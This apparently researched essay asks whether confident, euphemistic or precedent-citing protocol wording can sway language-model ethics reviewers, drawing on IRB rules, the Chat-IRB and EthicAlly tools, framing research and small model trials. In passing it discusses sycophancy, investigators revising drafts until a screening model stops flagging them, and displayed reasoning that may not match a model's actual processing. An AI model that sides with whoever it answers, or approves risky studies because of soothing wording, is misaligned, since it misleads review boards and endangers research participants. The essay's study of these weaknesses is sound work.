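# Can researchers talk an AI ethics reviewer into approving a risky study?

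## What ethics boards decide and how language models are being brought in

An ethics board is a committee that must approve a study before it starts. Boards that review studies on people are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and research ethics committees in many other countries. Animal studies go to separate committees. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* that an American animal committee expects a justification for the species and the number of animals, a plan for limiting pain, and adherence to the principles of replacing, reducing and refining animal use. The researcher (the investigator) sends the board a protocol, a document that describes the study, its risks and its safeguards. The board then approves the study, asks for changes or rejects it.

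A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read a protocol in under a minute and list the ethical problems it detects. Bioethicists have proposed using these models to help ethics boards, and some universities already offer them to investigators. But the investigator, who wants a particular verdict, writes nearly everything the model reads. A model that treated confident or soothing prose as a sign of safety would approve risky studies for people who write well. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether this happens with ethics applications, so any answer has to rely on related evidence.

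### What a board has to establish

In the United States, the criteria come mainly from the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies have adopted in the same words. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the version that took effect in July 2018 in *UNOFFICIAL Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A key term in the rule is "minimal risk," which means that the harm or discomfort participants can expect is no more likely and no greater than what people encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

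That term determines which of three routes a study takes, which *Exemptions and Institutional Review Board Review* (2020) describes as tiers of risk. Exempt research is low-risk and does not have to meet the rule's requirements for informed consent, approval of later changes or yearly review. Expedited review covers research of no more than minimal risk. The board must still approve the study and consider consent, but one experienced member can do the review. Research above minimal risk goes to the full board.

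The expedited route also limits the lone reviewer, who can approve a study or pass it upward but cannot refuse it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020), a board may disapprove a study only after non-expedited review. An investigator therefore benefits considerably from getting a study onto a lower tier, and the placement depends on someone's judgement of how the study's risks compare with those of ordinary life.

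To approve a study, a board must find that it meets every requirement on a list. These requirements were still in force in July 2026, according to *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. First, the study must minimise risk. Its design must be sound and must not expose participants to unnecessary risk, and where appropriate it should use procedures they would undergo anyway for diagnosis or treatment. The remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study, according to the text of the rule in The Chicago School's *45 CFR 46.111 Criteria for IRB approval of research*. The selection of participants must be equitable. Boards should take particular care over people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, including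 children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity and people at an economic or educational disadvantage, according to the Social Security Administration's copy of the rule. The investigator must also seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative.

These criteria are mandatory for research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. A university may have more latitude with other research. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, an August 2026 policy page, allows the board to adapt the criteria for minimal-risk work outside federal oversight.

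Boards count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, but under one clause they should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. An investigator can therefore try to persuade a board by citing a study's value to society, while the board should not count society's possible losses against it. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that some bioethicists think the clause restricts boards too much.

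Words such as "reasonable" and "equitable" leave a lot to each board's judgement. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found wide variation in how boards interpret the regulations, and notes that some protocols went to a full board while very similar studies were ruled exempt.

### What the reviewer sees

Before a study starts, an ethics board has little to inspect except the protocol, the consent form, the recruitment material and the investigator's written answers to its queries. Members of a local board may also know the investigator, the hospital or the community, but a language model usually has only the text.

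*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) includes an invented protocol that shows how the order of information can make an ethical problem easier to miss. A surgeon plans to interview patients about their recovery from joint replacement. The ethics section first promises written consent and says patients will be told that taking part is voluntary and does not affect their care. It discloses only afterwards that the interviewer is the lead consultant on the patients' own ward. Nothing in the protocol is false or hidden, but the patients depend on the person asking them to take part, and a hurried reader could be reassured before reaching that problem.

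Framing here means changing how a study is presented without changing its procedures, risks or safeguards. An investigator can assert with certainty that a study is safe without giving evidence, describe a harmful procedure in mild or technical words, or claim that boards have approved similar studies before. A reviewer cannot check that last claim from the protocol, though a board with searchable records could. If framing changes the verdict, two identical studies can get different verdicts.

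A protocol can also mislead when nobody is trying to persuade. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb cite Ellen Roche, who died after inhaling hexamethonium in a Johns Hopkins University study, as an example of what can go wrong when investigators do not review the background literature thoroughly. A board that relies on the investigator's summary will miss what the summary leaves out. Hosseini and colleagues expect language models to add to this danger when they are used in drafting, because a model's summary of drug-safety data may omit or understate risks and so mislead the research team and then the board. Some drafting errors are easier to spot. San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* warns that applications drafted with generative AI often list different study procedures in different places.

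### Chat-IRB and EthicAlly

Chat-IRB is a detailed proposal for a model that works on the board's side. It appeared in January 2025 as a preprint, *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (2025), and that August in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Porsdam Mann and colleagues start from familiar complaints that boards are slow, inconsistent and thinly staffed, and lack a searchable record of their past decisions. They argue that general-purpose models sometimes lack the specialised knowledge that ethics review needs and cannot fully account for a particular institution's rules and population.

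Their remedy has two main technical parts, fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised body of text. Chat-IRB would be fine-tuned first on regulations, good practice and the research-ethics literature, then on a single institution's policies, procedures and past decisions. Retrieval means that the model searches a store of documents, such as past decisions and current guidelines, while it writes its answer, so that its output is based on text a person can look up.

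The finished model would screen submissions for missing information and ethical concerns, and suggest whether each should be exempt or receive expedited or full-board review. It would write a preliminary report on each protocol that passes the screen, with a summary, relevant precedents and a tentative weighing of risk and benefit. It would also compare the board's pending decisions with earlier ones and flag departures. Board members could ask it questions while they deliberate. People would still make the difficult judgement calls and the final decision.

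Porsdam Mann and colleagues want rigorous testing before deployment, including tests of accuracy, fairness and legal compliance and comparisons with human boards' decisions in similar cases. After launch, the model would be trained further on the differences between its first output and the board's final decision. The plan does not include submitting the same study in several wordings, and agreement with past decisions would not show whether wording affects the model's output. A model that learns from approved protocols might also learn the phrasing they share, along with the reasons for approving them, though this is conjecture.

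EthicAlly is a working prototype meant to flag problems that an ethics committee would probably raise, early enough for the researcher to fix them. It is for the many social scientists in Austria who have neither training in research ethics nor a board to turn to. Austrian law requires ethics review for biomedical studies but not for social science, although journals and funders increasingly expect proof of review. Grohmann, who heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution, does not claim that EthicAlly could automate any part of a committee's work.

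The researcher fills in EthicAlly's web form with a discipline, a country and the proposal. They can also describe any ethical considerations they have already identified, so their own view of the ethics is part of the input. The software sends all this to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with fixed instructions to check the proposal against standard codes such as the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. Principles such as informed consent, confidentiality and the avoidance of harm apply to every study, while others, such as cultural sensitivity or care for people with past trauma, apply where relevant. The model returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds, which gives the study a risk score from 1 to 5 and ends with suggestions. EthicAlly does not accept proposals for clinical research.

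Two of Grohmann's design choices are unusual. Grohmann had Claude write the first version of the instructions, speculating that a model is well placed to judge what information it needs. Grohmann also picked Claude because Anthropic trains it using a written list of ethical principles, but noted that commercial content policies might make the model too cautious about legitimate research on violence, sexuality or extremism. In a first test on 25 invented proposals, EthicAlly missed the planted problem only once, and it called the surgeon's double role a major violation despite the assurances.

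### Adviser, screener, decision-maker

A language model can have three roles in ethics review. As an adviser, it helps the investigator before submission, as EthicAlly does. As a screener, it sorts submissions, flags concerns and drafts reports for the board's human members, as Chat-IRB would. As a decision-maker, it would issue the verdict. Grohmann knew of no proposal to automate review completely, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues reject the idea.

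A language model that screens studies for an ethics board could also take part in deciding on them. Joel Seah, who co-wrote the Chat-IRB proposal, told the newsletter SPIRIT in an interview, *Chat-IRB?*, that it is technically feasible to build a version that gives the board an analysis and a justification for approving, modifying or rejecting a study. Human involvement could then range from substantial to almost none. He was concerned about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without questioning it because it looks expert.

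The model's role matters because language models are known to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to side with the view or interest of the person they are answering, whatever the merits. Sycophancy differs from framing, which is a property of the text. A euphemism could mislead even a model without sycophancy by hiding the harm. An adviser answers the investigator directly, so sycophancy would push it towards saying the study is fine, whereas a screener answers the board, and the investigator can influence it only through the protocol.

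The consequences of a mistake also differ by role. If an adviser wrongly reassures an investigator, the board can still catch the problem. If a screener wrongly suggests that a study is exempt and a busy office agrees, the protocol may never reach a committee. No human would check a decision-maker's false approval, meaning approval of a study that should have been rejected or revised.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues would also let investigators run the board's screening tool on their own drafts. This should produce more complete applications, as intended, but it would also let an investigator revise a draft until the tool raises no more flags. Some of those revisions would improve the study and others only its description, and a clean result would look the same either way.

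### How far adoption has gone

Most of what universities have announced by October 2026 gives AI the adviser's role. Appalachian State University's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* (2025) describes a tool that checks researchers' draft applications for inconsistencies and clarity, and comments on whether the study may qualify for exemption. The board's office still makes every official determination. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) describes a slightly broader use, in which the office uses AI platforms daily to help draft its feedback. The office also gives researchers a prompt for having Claude "pre-review" their documents, but warns that this prompt is especially prone to hallucination (plausible but false output) and tells them to leave risk assessment to humans.

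The University of Alabama at Birmingham lists several tools as "available (or soon to be available)". One, IRBY, reads the application form and all attachments before staff see them and points out incomplete or unclear sections. Others draft protocols or help researchers find the right review route. The University of California, San Francisco is working with the software firm Huron to build a tool that is closer to a screener. According to UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025), a conference notice, it would validate determinations, automate checklists and flag compliance gaps in research that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. The eventual aim is for it to review the whole application before submission.

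The uses of AI in boards' internal work are more modest. Morningstar described a project at the University of Texas at Arlington, begun in December 2023, that applied AI to the board's spreadsheet of pending submissions. The university chose an internal task to avoid disturbing researchers.

None of these institutions describes a model that approves or rejects studies. Their announcements are limited evidence, because they are all American and include little about how individual reviewers use chatbots on their own. The available tools also vary in quality. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary review of 42 ChatGPT-based applications for preparing IRB submissions. Only four had any training specific to that purpose, and only five could describe what a board does, which research it reviews and what consent requires.

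### The case for and against

Much of the case for these tools rests on cost and time. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2023 report from an accreditation body that put an IRB's yearly budget at about $295,000 to $2.5 million, and an estimate of about $4.5 million for one leading American centre in 2024. Seah notes in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* that some offices consist of one person. He also argues in the SPIRIT interview that human bias in review is hard to detect and harder to correct, whereas developers can monitor and audit a model's outputs and retrain the model. This is an advantage, but only for biases that someone thinks to test for.

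Critics worry about invented facts, leaks of confidential details about participants, and unclear responsibility when a participant comes to harm. They also worry that board members will stop thinking hard once a machine has done the first reading, a risk that Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede. The two sides disagree more sharply over whether a model can explain its answers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues put considerable weight on newer models that display their reasoning step by step, because a human can then check the logic. Grohmann replies that the displayed reasoning does not always match the processing that produced the answer. Seah has since said that boards should not treat it as a cure-all until someone has validated tools built for the purpose. Grohmann's objection seems stronger, since a model whose answer was influenced by a confident tone could still display plausible reasons.

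Hosseini and colleagues conclude that humans must always make the final decision, because ethical oversight involves value judgements. Few people in the debate disagree, but this safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because a board member who decides from a model's summary may pick up any slant the model took from the protocol.

Two of that paper's authors, Daniel Eisenman and James Riddle, are executives at Advarra, a company that runs ethics boards for a fee. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) also argues that AI can help with efficiency and that people must remain the final decision-makers. Both claims serve the company's financial interests, since faster review attracts clients and a rule that humans decide protects the service it sells. Advarra also has its own AI business. In a promotional podcast, Fierce Biotech's *Unlocking Unstructured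 Data with AI for Optimized Protocol Development*, an Advarra executive explains how the company uses past IRB data to help research sponsors avoid delays and amendments. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that critics fear commercial boards will put efficiency ahead of thoroughness.

This doesn't make Advarra's position wrong, and Grohmann, who doesn't sell reviews, also wants people to decide. In its statement, Advarra warns that AI can generate convincing but incorrect content that misleads those making oversight decisions, but it does not mention that an investigator's convincing content could mislead the AI.

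## When a researcher's argument should change the verdict

A protocol is partly an argument that a study is worth its risks, and a board should accept the argument if it is good. So a reviewer that changes its verdict after reading a better-argued protocol may be right to do so. To call the change a mistake, we need to know what should affect a reviewer's verdict, and by how much.

A simple standard is that a good reviewer changes its verdict when the facts change but not when only the framing does. The two are hard to tell apart because a reassuring sentence in a protocol can also be evidence.

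### One study in five versions

Suppose a researcher wants to learn how pain affects stress hormones in adolescents. She plans to withhold pain relief from 40 patients for four hours after surgery they need anyway, and to take blood samples during that time. Withholding the drugs has no medical purpose. The parents consent and the patients agree. Her protocol could be written in five ways that differ only in the central passage.

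| Version | Text of the protocol | What differs from the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "After surgery, we will withhold pain relief from 40 patients aged 13 to 17 for four hours and measure their stress hormones." | Nothing |
| Confident | The plain text, plus: "This procedure is clearly safe." | An assurance without evidence |
| Euphemistic | "After surgery, 40 patients aged 13 to 17 will have a brief analgesic deferral (four hours) while we measure their stress hormones." | The wording |
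| Claimed precedent | The plain text, plus: "Approved at three universities." | A claim that the reviewer cannot check from the protocol |
| Rescue medication | The plain text, plus: "Any patient who asks for pain relief will receive it at once." | A safeguard |

The plain version should fail. The adolescents would suffer pain that ordinary care prevents and gain nothing from it. The researcher could probably learn much of what she wants by measuring hormones in patients who receive normal treatment, since their pain varies anyway. Under the Common Rule, the risk is unnecessary, and it falls on a group that boards should take particular care to protect.

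The confident, euphemistic and precedent versions describe the same four hours, so a reviewer should reject them too unless their extra sentences contain real evidence. Rescue medication changes the study itself, because no patient would have to stay in pain for longer than it takes a nurse to arrive. Some doubts would remain, since a groggy 13-year-old may not ask for it, or may want to please the researcher. A careful reviewer might now request changes instead of rejecting the study, for instance that a nurse check each patient's pain every fifteen minutes and offer relief. It would be a mistake to approve the study outright because it now has a safeguard, or to repeat the objection to the plain version as if the researcher had added nothing.

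A researcher's argument can justify changing the verdict even if the study itself hasn't changed. Suppose she answers a rejection by citing two good trials in which the usual drug did no better than a placebo after this particular operation. Withholding the drug would then harm patients much less than the reviewer had assumed. The reviewer should take this evidence into account, because anyone can look it up.

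A reviewer that never changes its verdict is therefore also flawed. If it rejected all five versions in identical words, it would look perfectly resistant to persuasion, but it would have missed the one sentence that protects the patients. Investigators would soon learn that adding safeguards doesn't change the verdict.

### The invariance standard

In decision theory, invariance is the requirement that a choice should not depend on how the options are described (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*). If a decision-maker would agree, on reflection, that two descriptions present the same problem, both should lead to the same choice, even when the decision-maker has not reflected.

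People often violate this principle. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which participants chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of every 100 surgical patients survive the operation and the period just after it, and others read that 10 of every 100 die. Those who read the death figures were more likely to choose radiation, which kills nobody during treatment. The wording influenced experienced physicians no less than clinic patients, so medical training alone doesn't seem to remove the effect.

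Moral philosophy gives a further reason for an ethical verdict to stay the same when only the wording changes. Philosophers often hold that moral properties supervene on natural ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines one set of properties as supervening on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. If the plain and euphemistic versions describe the same study, that study cannot be acceptable under one name and unacceptable under the other, so a reviewer that approves one version and rejects the other is wrong about at least one of them.

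This reveals a fault in a reviewer without anyone first having to settle the right verdict, on which ethicists may disagree. But a reviewer can be consistently wrong. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call invariance a coherence norm, a constraint on how choices fit together that leaves open what anyone should choose. A reviewer would satisfy it by approving all five versions or by rejecting them all.

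McKenzie and colleagues also argue that inconsistent choices show an error only if we assume that one option really is the best and that the wording itself conveys no relevant information. The second assumption is the bigger problem for the confident and precedent versions, since each adds a claim that might be true and relevant to the risk.

### What a confident claim is worth

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. McKenzie and colleagues note that people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, and that listeners infer this from the phrase. In another experiment they describe, participants who had read about an impressive research team were more likely to report its number of successes than participants who had read about a weak one, so their choice of words revealed their opinion of the team. Holmes, Wu and colleagues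 (2026) give the same explanation for the well-known finding that people rate ground beef more favourably when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Listeners may infer from "75% lean" that beef is typically less lean, and rate it accordingly.

By this reasoning, a reviewer might be right to give some weight to an investigator's tone. When a surgeon tells a colleague that an operation is safe, that is usually evidence that it is. But an investigator seeking approval has a reason to sound positive however good or bad the study is, so a positive tone is much weaker evidence.

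In a conference poster, *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) tested how people handle such a conflict of interest. They paired 146 students, one as messenger and one as guesser. The messenger chose between equivalent descriptions, and the guesser tried to infer from that choice whether a hidden reference point was high or low. In the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the guesser was right, and messengers chose informative wording from which guessers drew useful conclusions. In the next 16 rounds, the messenger scored only when the guesser was wrong. Messengers then stopped choosing their words according to the reference point, and guessers' inferences no longer differed systematically with the wording.

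The students could see exactly when their interests diverged. This is harder to see in ethics review, because the investigator and the board both want to avoid harming a patient, but only the investigator badly needs the approval. Still, the experiment suggests that a competent listener considers what a speaker stands to gain before drawing conclusions from the speaker's wording.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little a cheap assertion should count. What matters is how much more often the evidence turns up when a study is acceptable than when it is not. Suppose a reviewer starts with a probability of 0.60 that a study is acceptable. Suppose also that 95% of investigators with acceptable studies assert that their study is safe, and that 90% of investigators with unacceptable studies assert it too. These numbers are invented, but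 the second need not imply that anyone is lying, since most people believe in their own projects. After reading the assertion, the reviewer should calculate:

P(acceptable, given the assertion) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 0.61

The assertion is worth about one percentage point. Now suppose the investigator submits an independent safety report instead, of a kind that comes out favourable for 80% of acceptable studies and 20% of unacceptable ones:

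P(acceptable, given the report) = (0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.86

A favourable report is four times as likely if the study is acceptable as if it is not, whereas the assertion is only about 1.06 times as likely. A starting probability of 0.60 is also generous for the pain study. If the reviewer started at 0.10, the assertion would raise the probability only to about 0.11, and the favourable report would raise it to 0.31, still far too low for approval.

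A reviewer should count repeated reassurances only once, because they express one person's opinion. A long protocol may contain ten of them, spread across the summary, the risk section, the consent form and elsewhere. A reviewer that treated each one as independent evidence would move from 0.60 to about 0.72 without learning anything new.

On the same numbers, failing to assert safety should count against a study. If 95% of investigators with acceptable studies assert safety and 90% of those with unacceptable studies do, silence is twice as common among the unacceptable studies (10% against 5%). A reviewer who noticed the silence should lower the probability that the study is acceptable from 0.60 to about 0.43, and so should rate the plain version below the confident one. But this inference is sensitive to small changes in the figures. If 94% of investigators with unacceptable studies asserted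 safety, instead of 90%, silence would lower the probability only to about 0.56. A board could also remove the problem by requiring every applicant to state whether the study is safe, and if everyone then said yes, the statement would carry no information.

Real expertise is a harder case, because ignoring it would be as wrong as believing everyone. Suppose an anaesthetist who has looked after adolescents for twenty years calls the pain study safe. If she regularly tells colleagues that their plans are too dangerous, her assurance is more informative, because she withholds it when it isn't deserved. If she called 90% of acceptable studies safe and only 30% of unacceptable ones, her word would raise the reviewer's probability that the study is acceptable from 0.60 to about 0.82.

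A reviewer should give her word only limited weight. She may judge her own study less strictly than other people's. A model that has only the text may be unable to confirm that she has the experience she claims, and anyone can write "in my expert opinion". Most importantly, her expertise covers only part of the question. She may be right that four hours of untreated pain after this operation does no lasting physical damage, and call the study "safe" for that reason, but it would still be unacceptable because the pain is itself a harm. A reviewer should ask for her reasons, which it can examine without deciding how much to trust her.

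A reviewer that knows the subject also has less need to rely on tone. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged a basketball player who either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. The wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what a typical player manages. The same people were as susceptible as anyone else when asked about a medical treatment. By analogy, a reviewer that knows how much pain usually follows an operation has less reason to infer it from the investigator's adjectives, though it wouldn't learn this from the regulations. Experiments in which users or authorities state the answer give some evidence on whether language models discount confident claims as they should.

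### Euphemism and the accurate technical term

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) explains why mild words make harm easier. In his account, people normally keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. Moral disengagement is the set of mental manoeuvres people use to switch off that self-condemnation without giving up their standards. One manoeuvre is euphemistic labelling. Bandura cites an experiment by Diener and colleagues in which people behaved much more cruelly when the experimenters gave assaultive actions a sanitised name than when they called them aggression.

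Bandura describes several ways this language works. Sanitising words hide what is repugnant about an act, as when officials call the civilians their bombs kill "collateral damage". Passive sentences that name no one responsible make harm look like the work of nameless forces. People also borrow the jargon of a respectable trade to make something else seem respectable, as when members of the Nixon administration called a criminal conspiracy a "game plan".

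"Brief analgesic deferral" is a euphemism for withholding pain relief. "Analgesic" names the drug without mentioning the pain, "deferral" suggests that relief is coming, and "brief" is an opinion about four hours. The phrase uses the language of hospital care, where a delay normally serves the patient, and it omits that someone is withholding the drug. The euphemistic version still includes the number of hours. If it had said only "brief", it would have left out a fact, and the reviewer should have asked how long the patients would wait.

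Other parts of Bandura's account would fit the same protocol. Moral justification presents harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose, and the investigator can cite the knowledge she hopes to gain. Advantageous comparison makes conduct look good beside something worse. For example, she might write that patients once endured whole operations without anaesthesia. Bandura thinks that justification, sanitising language and comparison together are the most powerful means of moral disengagement.

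Bandura's theory concerns people who do harm, so it applies more directly to the investigator than to a reviewer. After months of talking about "deferral" with her colleagues, she may no longer picture a child in pain, and she may use the euphemism in her protocol sincerely. The theory plausibly extends to the board, which authorises the harm and may also prefer not to picture it. Extending it to a language model is more doubtful, because the mechanism depends on a person expecting to feel guilt, and we need not suppose that a model does. A model might still respond to mild wording for a simpler reason, such as an association in its training text between clinical language and acceptable conduct. Experiments that describe the same conduct in different words can measure this effect without establishing its cause.

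A technical term is sometimes the accurate one, so a reviewer cannot treat all technical language as suspect. Suppose a different protocol proposes "opioid-sparing analgesia" for adolescents after surgery. This means treating pain with other drugs or methods so that patients need fewer opioids, though an outsider may hear it as another polite name for withholding pain relief. A reviewer that translated it as "denying strong painkillers to children" would be misdescribing the treatment, and might reject a study that gives its patients good care.

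A reviewer can tell the two terms apart by restating each in ordinary words, including who will do what to whom, for how long, and what the patient will feel. "Opioid-sparing analgesia" is a shorter way of saying that patients will receive different pain relief. "Brief analgesic deferral" obscures the fact that a researcher will leave adolescents without pain relief for four hours.

Tversky and Kahneman discuss a more systematic version of this remedy. If a decision-maker converted every description into one standard form before judging it, the original wording could not affect the choice. They note that human vision does something similar automatically, so a white circle still looks white and circular from an angle in dim light. People do not do this spontaneously with decisions. A board could require it, but if a model writes the standard form from the investigator's text, "brief" may well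 reappear in the summary.

### Precedent

The argument that a study was "approved at three universities" relies on a reasonable principle, that similar cases should be treated alike. If a board rejects a study a month after approving a nearly identical one, the investigator has a fair complaint. Earlier decisions can also save a board from working out the same problem twice, and Chat-IRB would check new decisions against old ones for consistency.

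The principle is little help on its own. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, traces it to Aristotle and argues that it is close to an empty tautology until someone supplies a criterion of likeness. The three universities may have approved studies in which adults waited for half an hour and could have pain relief on request. Those studies would resemble the present one in measuring stress hormones after surgery but differ from it in the respects that matter to the patients.

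Even a superficial comparison can persuade people before anyone has checked whether it fits. Bandura describes research by Gilovich in which people judged how the United States should respond to a totalitarian threat against a small country. They favoured more intervention when the crisis was likened to Munich, where the democracies appeased Hitler, than when it was likened to Vietnam.

Precedent does not bind ethics boards as it binds courts. Common-law courts must follow earlier decisions even if those decisions were legally wrong when they were made, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* distinguishes precedent, which binds even a judge who disagrees with it, from analogy, which only helps a decision-maker find the best answer now. For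 an ethics board, another university's approval is at most an analogy, and it is not one of the regulatory criteria.

The claim in the precedent version has several weaknesses as evidence. An investigator who mentions three approvals may leave out two refusals. If the boards relied on one another's decisions, their approvals amount to one independent judgement. And if they read about a "brief analgesic deferral", the euphemism may have influenced their approvals too. The reviewer can address some of these problems by asking for the approved protocols and the boards' reasons. These would turn a claim that is easy to make into evidence closer to the independent safety report.

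Suppose she supplies them, and all three studies did withhold pain relief from adolescents for four hours, as hers would. But the minutes show that the boards hardly discussed the pain and approved the studies because the principal investigator was well known. A court might have to follow such a decision. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that when a court is only reasoning by analogy, an earlier case without a convincing rationale has no weight. The rule for analogies seems right for ethics boards too.

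The researcher could still object that it is unfair to refuse her what others were allowed. She has a point, but her interest in equal treatment matters less than 40 adolescents' interest in not being in pain. A board that realizes its earlier approval was a poor decision can instead restore equal treatment by reviewing that study again, if it is still running.

A list of approvals can also influence a reviewer in a subtler way. Bandura writes that people will do things they would normally repudiate if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the consequences. He is describing people who carry out orders, but a reviewer that sees three approvals might similarly feel that others have already taken responsibility for the decision. The second and third boards could have felt the same about the approvals before theirs.

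### The objection that no description is neutral

A critic might say that the plain version is also a framing. "Withhold pain relief" draws attention to suffering and the person who causes it, while "measure stress hormones" draws attention to the science. Every description emphasizes some facts over others, so a reviewer that uses the plain version as its baseline is just choosing one slant over another.

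Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, defends this idea philosophically. He argues that people always choose between outcomes under some description, and that different descriptions bring out different reasons. His example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter before the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational, because a complicated situation may call for a complicated response.

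One can accept much of this and still keep the invariance standard, which requires only two descriptions and agreement that they describe the same study. Neither description has to be neutral. If a reviewer rejects the plain version and approves the euphemistic one, the reviewer is inconsistent, whichever version is closer to neutral. Likewise, a hostile version, in which researchers "leave children in agony", should not lead a reviewer to reject an otherwise acceptable study.

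Agamemnon also has both descriptions in mind, which is why he is torn. A reviewer that has read only about an analgesic deferral has only the investigator's description, and may never consider the reasons that the other description would bring out. Bermúdez's argument seems to favour a reviewer that deliberately looks at a study from several sides, including the adolescent's, before it decides. He distinguishes his examples from the classic framing experiments, in which participants typically don't notice that the options are equivalent and back away from their answers when someone points it out.

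McKenzie and colleagues found that people changed their answers less often than that. In one of their experiments, 45% of participants gave different ratings to ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". When the experimenters then showed everyone the two descriptions side by side and explained that they were otherwise identical, only 15% changed their answers. But people rating beef are giving their own opinion and don't have to explain it to anyone. A board decides what may happen to someone else, so it should be able to give a reason for its verdict that it would still accept after reading a description of the study framed the other way.

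The objection is stronger when a study is borderline. Suppose the researcher adds rescue medication and regular pain checks. Some sensible reviewers would approve the study and others would ask for more changes, because they weigh the knowledge gained against the remaining discomfort differently. McKenzie and colleagues argue that such cases may have no single best option. If so, a reviewer whose verdict changed with the wording would have given two defensible answers, and the change alone would not show that either was wrong.

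That defence works better for a single verdict than for a pattern of verdicts. Investigators choose how to describe their studies, so if reassuring descriptions regularly tipped borderline studies towards approval, investigators who wrote that way would get approval without the safeguards that others had to add, and would expose their own participants to the extra risk.

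## Trials of language models on ethics-review tasks

Knowing what a language model notices in an unpolished protocol helps in judging whether wording can sway it. Several research groups have tested models on protocols, consent documents or invented cases. Their trials are small, and developers have since replaced most of the models. In almost all of the trials, researchers asked the model to find things in a document, not to decide whether the study may go ahead.

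The first trials are mainly of historical interest. Grohmann describes two studies from 2024 by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, whose models included GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant. In one, three AI platforms worked through ten cases of the kind IRBs review. The platforms recognised conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, and suggested criteria for expedited review. But some of the models tested in the two studies missed crucial issues, and generally supplied them only after a further question such as "how should the consent form be designed?", which a user would know to ask only after noticing the omission.

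Grohmann partly blames the instructions, which told the model to assume it was an IRB member but did not specify the discipline, the country or the rules that applied. The cases had also been published, so they may have been in the models' training data.

### Two ethicists and two chatbots

Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj made the most detailed comparison with human reviewers in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (2025). They adapted a real proposal for a study of "Sephora kids", minors who promote beauty products on YouTube and TikTok. Under the proposal, researchers would collect videos with hashtags such as #tweenbeauty, transcribe the speech, and compare how people talked about make-up before and after 2020. They would have no contact with the children in the videos.

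Two ethicists independently reviewed the 1,700-word proposal. One had worked on the ethics of clinical trials for more than ten years, and the other had served on institutional ethics committees for more than five. The free web versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reviewed it five times each under nearly the same instructions. Every reviewer had to list the main ethical issues, assess how well the proposal dealt with each, and suggest improvements, all in 500 to 1,000 words. The table shows how many reports raised each issue.

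| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias or noise in the data | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable participants | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in selecting subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance with the platforms' rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
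| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the study involves human subjects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan for sharing the findings | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

According to the paper's text, the ethicists identified eleven issues between them, but its table lists twelve. The text and table also give different counts for the plan to share the findings. The counts above follow the text, because only those fit the paper's average number of issues per report.

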